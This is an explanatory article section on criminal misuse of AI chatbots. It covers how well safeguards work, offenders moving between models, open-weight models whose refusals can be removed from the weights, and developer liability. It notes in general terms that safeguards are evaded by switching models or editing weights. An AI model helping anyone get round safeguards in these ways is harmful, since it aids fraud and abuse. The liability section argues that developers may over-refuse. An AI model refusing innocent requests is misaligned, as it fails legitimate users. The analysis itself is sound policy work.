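The University of Edinburgh's *AI fails to make inroads with cybercriminals*, a summary of the forum study, reports that safeguards on the major chatbots are significantly reducing harm. The researchers also saw early signs that some forum members could manipulate the chatbots' answers. Forum posts can show that safeguards frustrate people, but not how many crimes the safeguards prevent.

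In the misuse cases from December 2025 to August 2026 that Anthropic (2026) described, offenders used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no malicious activity on Fable or Mythos, which have stronger safeguards against cyber misuse. But Fable 5 and Mythos 5 only came out in June, and Anthropic suspended them within days, so offenders had much less time to misuse them. Anthropic could also have missed some misuse.

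A refusal from one company may also only send the offender to another. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) points out that offenders may use different models at different stages of one operation.

In another invented example, a company's safeguards stop 900 of 1,000 people who want help with a crime. If half of those 900 then get help from another model, 550 of the 1,000 still get it. The company would record a 90% reduction, but the true reduction would be 45%. That would still be worthwhile, and the reduction would probably be larger among people acting on impulse, like many of those who used Grok, than among organised groups.

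### Models that anyone can download

People who are blocked by one developer can easily switch to an open-weight model. The filters, bans and identity checks described above all depend on the developer's computers, so they don't come with a downloaded model. Trained refusals do, because they are part of the model's weights, but anyone who has the weights can change them. Inside Privacy, summarising the 2026 International AI Safety Report, says that a developer cannot recall a model after releasing it. A company can correct a mistake in its own chatbot the same day, but it can't correct the copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

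Openness also has large benefits. Researchers can examine how a model works and repeat each other's experiments on the same version, which is impossible if a company changes or withdraws it. Small firms can build products without depending on a competitor's prices and rules. A hospital can run a model on its own computers, so no patient records leave the building. Defenders can also use an open-weight model when a company's filters wrongly block them.

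In late 2026 the best open-weight models were some months behind the leading closed ones. Safeguards on the leading models may therefore give defenders some months to prepare for the most demanding uses, such as breaking into well-protected networks. The lag hardly matters for harms such as fake nudes or convincing fake letters from a bank, because offenders can already run models that are good enough to produce them.

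Whether a developer should release a model depends partly on its marginal risk, the measure Kapoor and colleagues proposed. If several similar models are already available, releasing one more adds little risk. The first open-weight model with a dangerous new ability could add a lot, and nobody can undo that release if the ability proves more harmful than expected.

### Who should answer for misuse?

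Criminal law mainly holds the user responsible. Fraud is still a crime when a chatbot writes the letter. AI companies also hold users responsible in their rules. OpenAI, for example, makes Daybreak users responsible for testing only systems they have permission to test. But police often cannot identify the user, or find that the user lives in a country that will not extradite them.

Anthropic compares the developer to a locksmith. A locksmith who breaks into a house is more to blame than one who teaches a lockpicking class to someone who later breaks in, though Anthropic thinks both may have done wrong. The comparison fits a chatbot that gives advice better than an agent that carries out the steps itself. Unlike a locksmith, who sees the few dozen people he teaches, a developer serves millions of strangers, but it can watch for patterns across all of them.

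Lawmakers have given developers some duties, mostly to manage risk. OpenAI (2026) names two sources of such requirements: California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the code of practice for general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act. The Californian law makes large developers publish how they handle catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents. The European code is voluntary, and developers can use it to show that they meet the AI Act's binding duties. Neither gives a fraud victim a simple way to recover money from the developer whose model wrote the scam messages.

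Compensation depends on other laws. From 9 December 2026, EU countries must apply a directive that treats software as a product, so people can claim for injury, damaged property or lost data caused by defective software. The directive generally does not cover purely financial losses, which excludes most fraud. It also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, which may protect some developers of open-weight models. In the United States, a 1996 law protects platforms from most claims over what their users post, but courts have not settled whether it covers text that a company's own model generates.

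Platforms and banks have duties too, under rules such as the American one on removing intimate images and the British one on refunding fraud victims. These companies can prevent some of the harm more easily than the victims can.

People who want developers to be liable for misuse argue that developers profit from the models and can improve safeguards for everybody. Without liability, a developer's main reason to spend money on catching offenders is its reputation. Opponents argue that liability would make developers refuse too much, because they would pay for the harm but receive little of the benefit of a good answer. If each harmful answer cost a company $10,000 in damages and each wrongful refusal cost it two cents in lost business, it could refuse almost 500,000 innocent requests to stop one malicious request and still save money.

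One compromise is to hold developers liable only if they failed to take reasonable precautions. Britain's offence for suppliers of nudification tools already works somewhat like this. The rule is harder to apply to open-weight models, because a developer that tested its model carefully may have done everything reasonable before release, and can do almost nothing once someone else has removed the safeguards.
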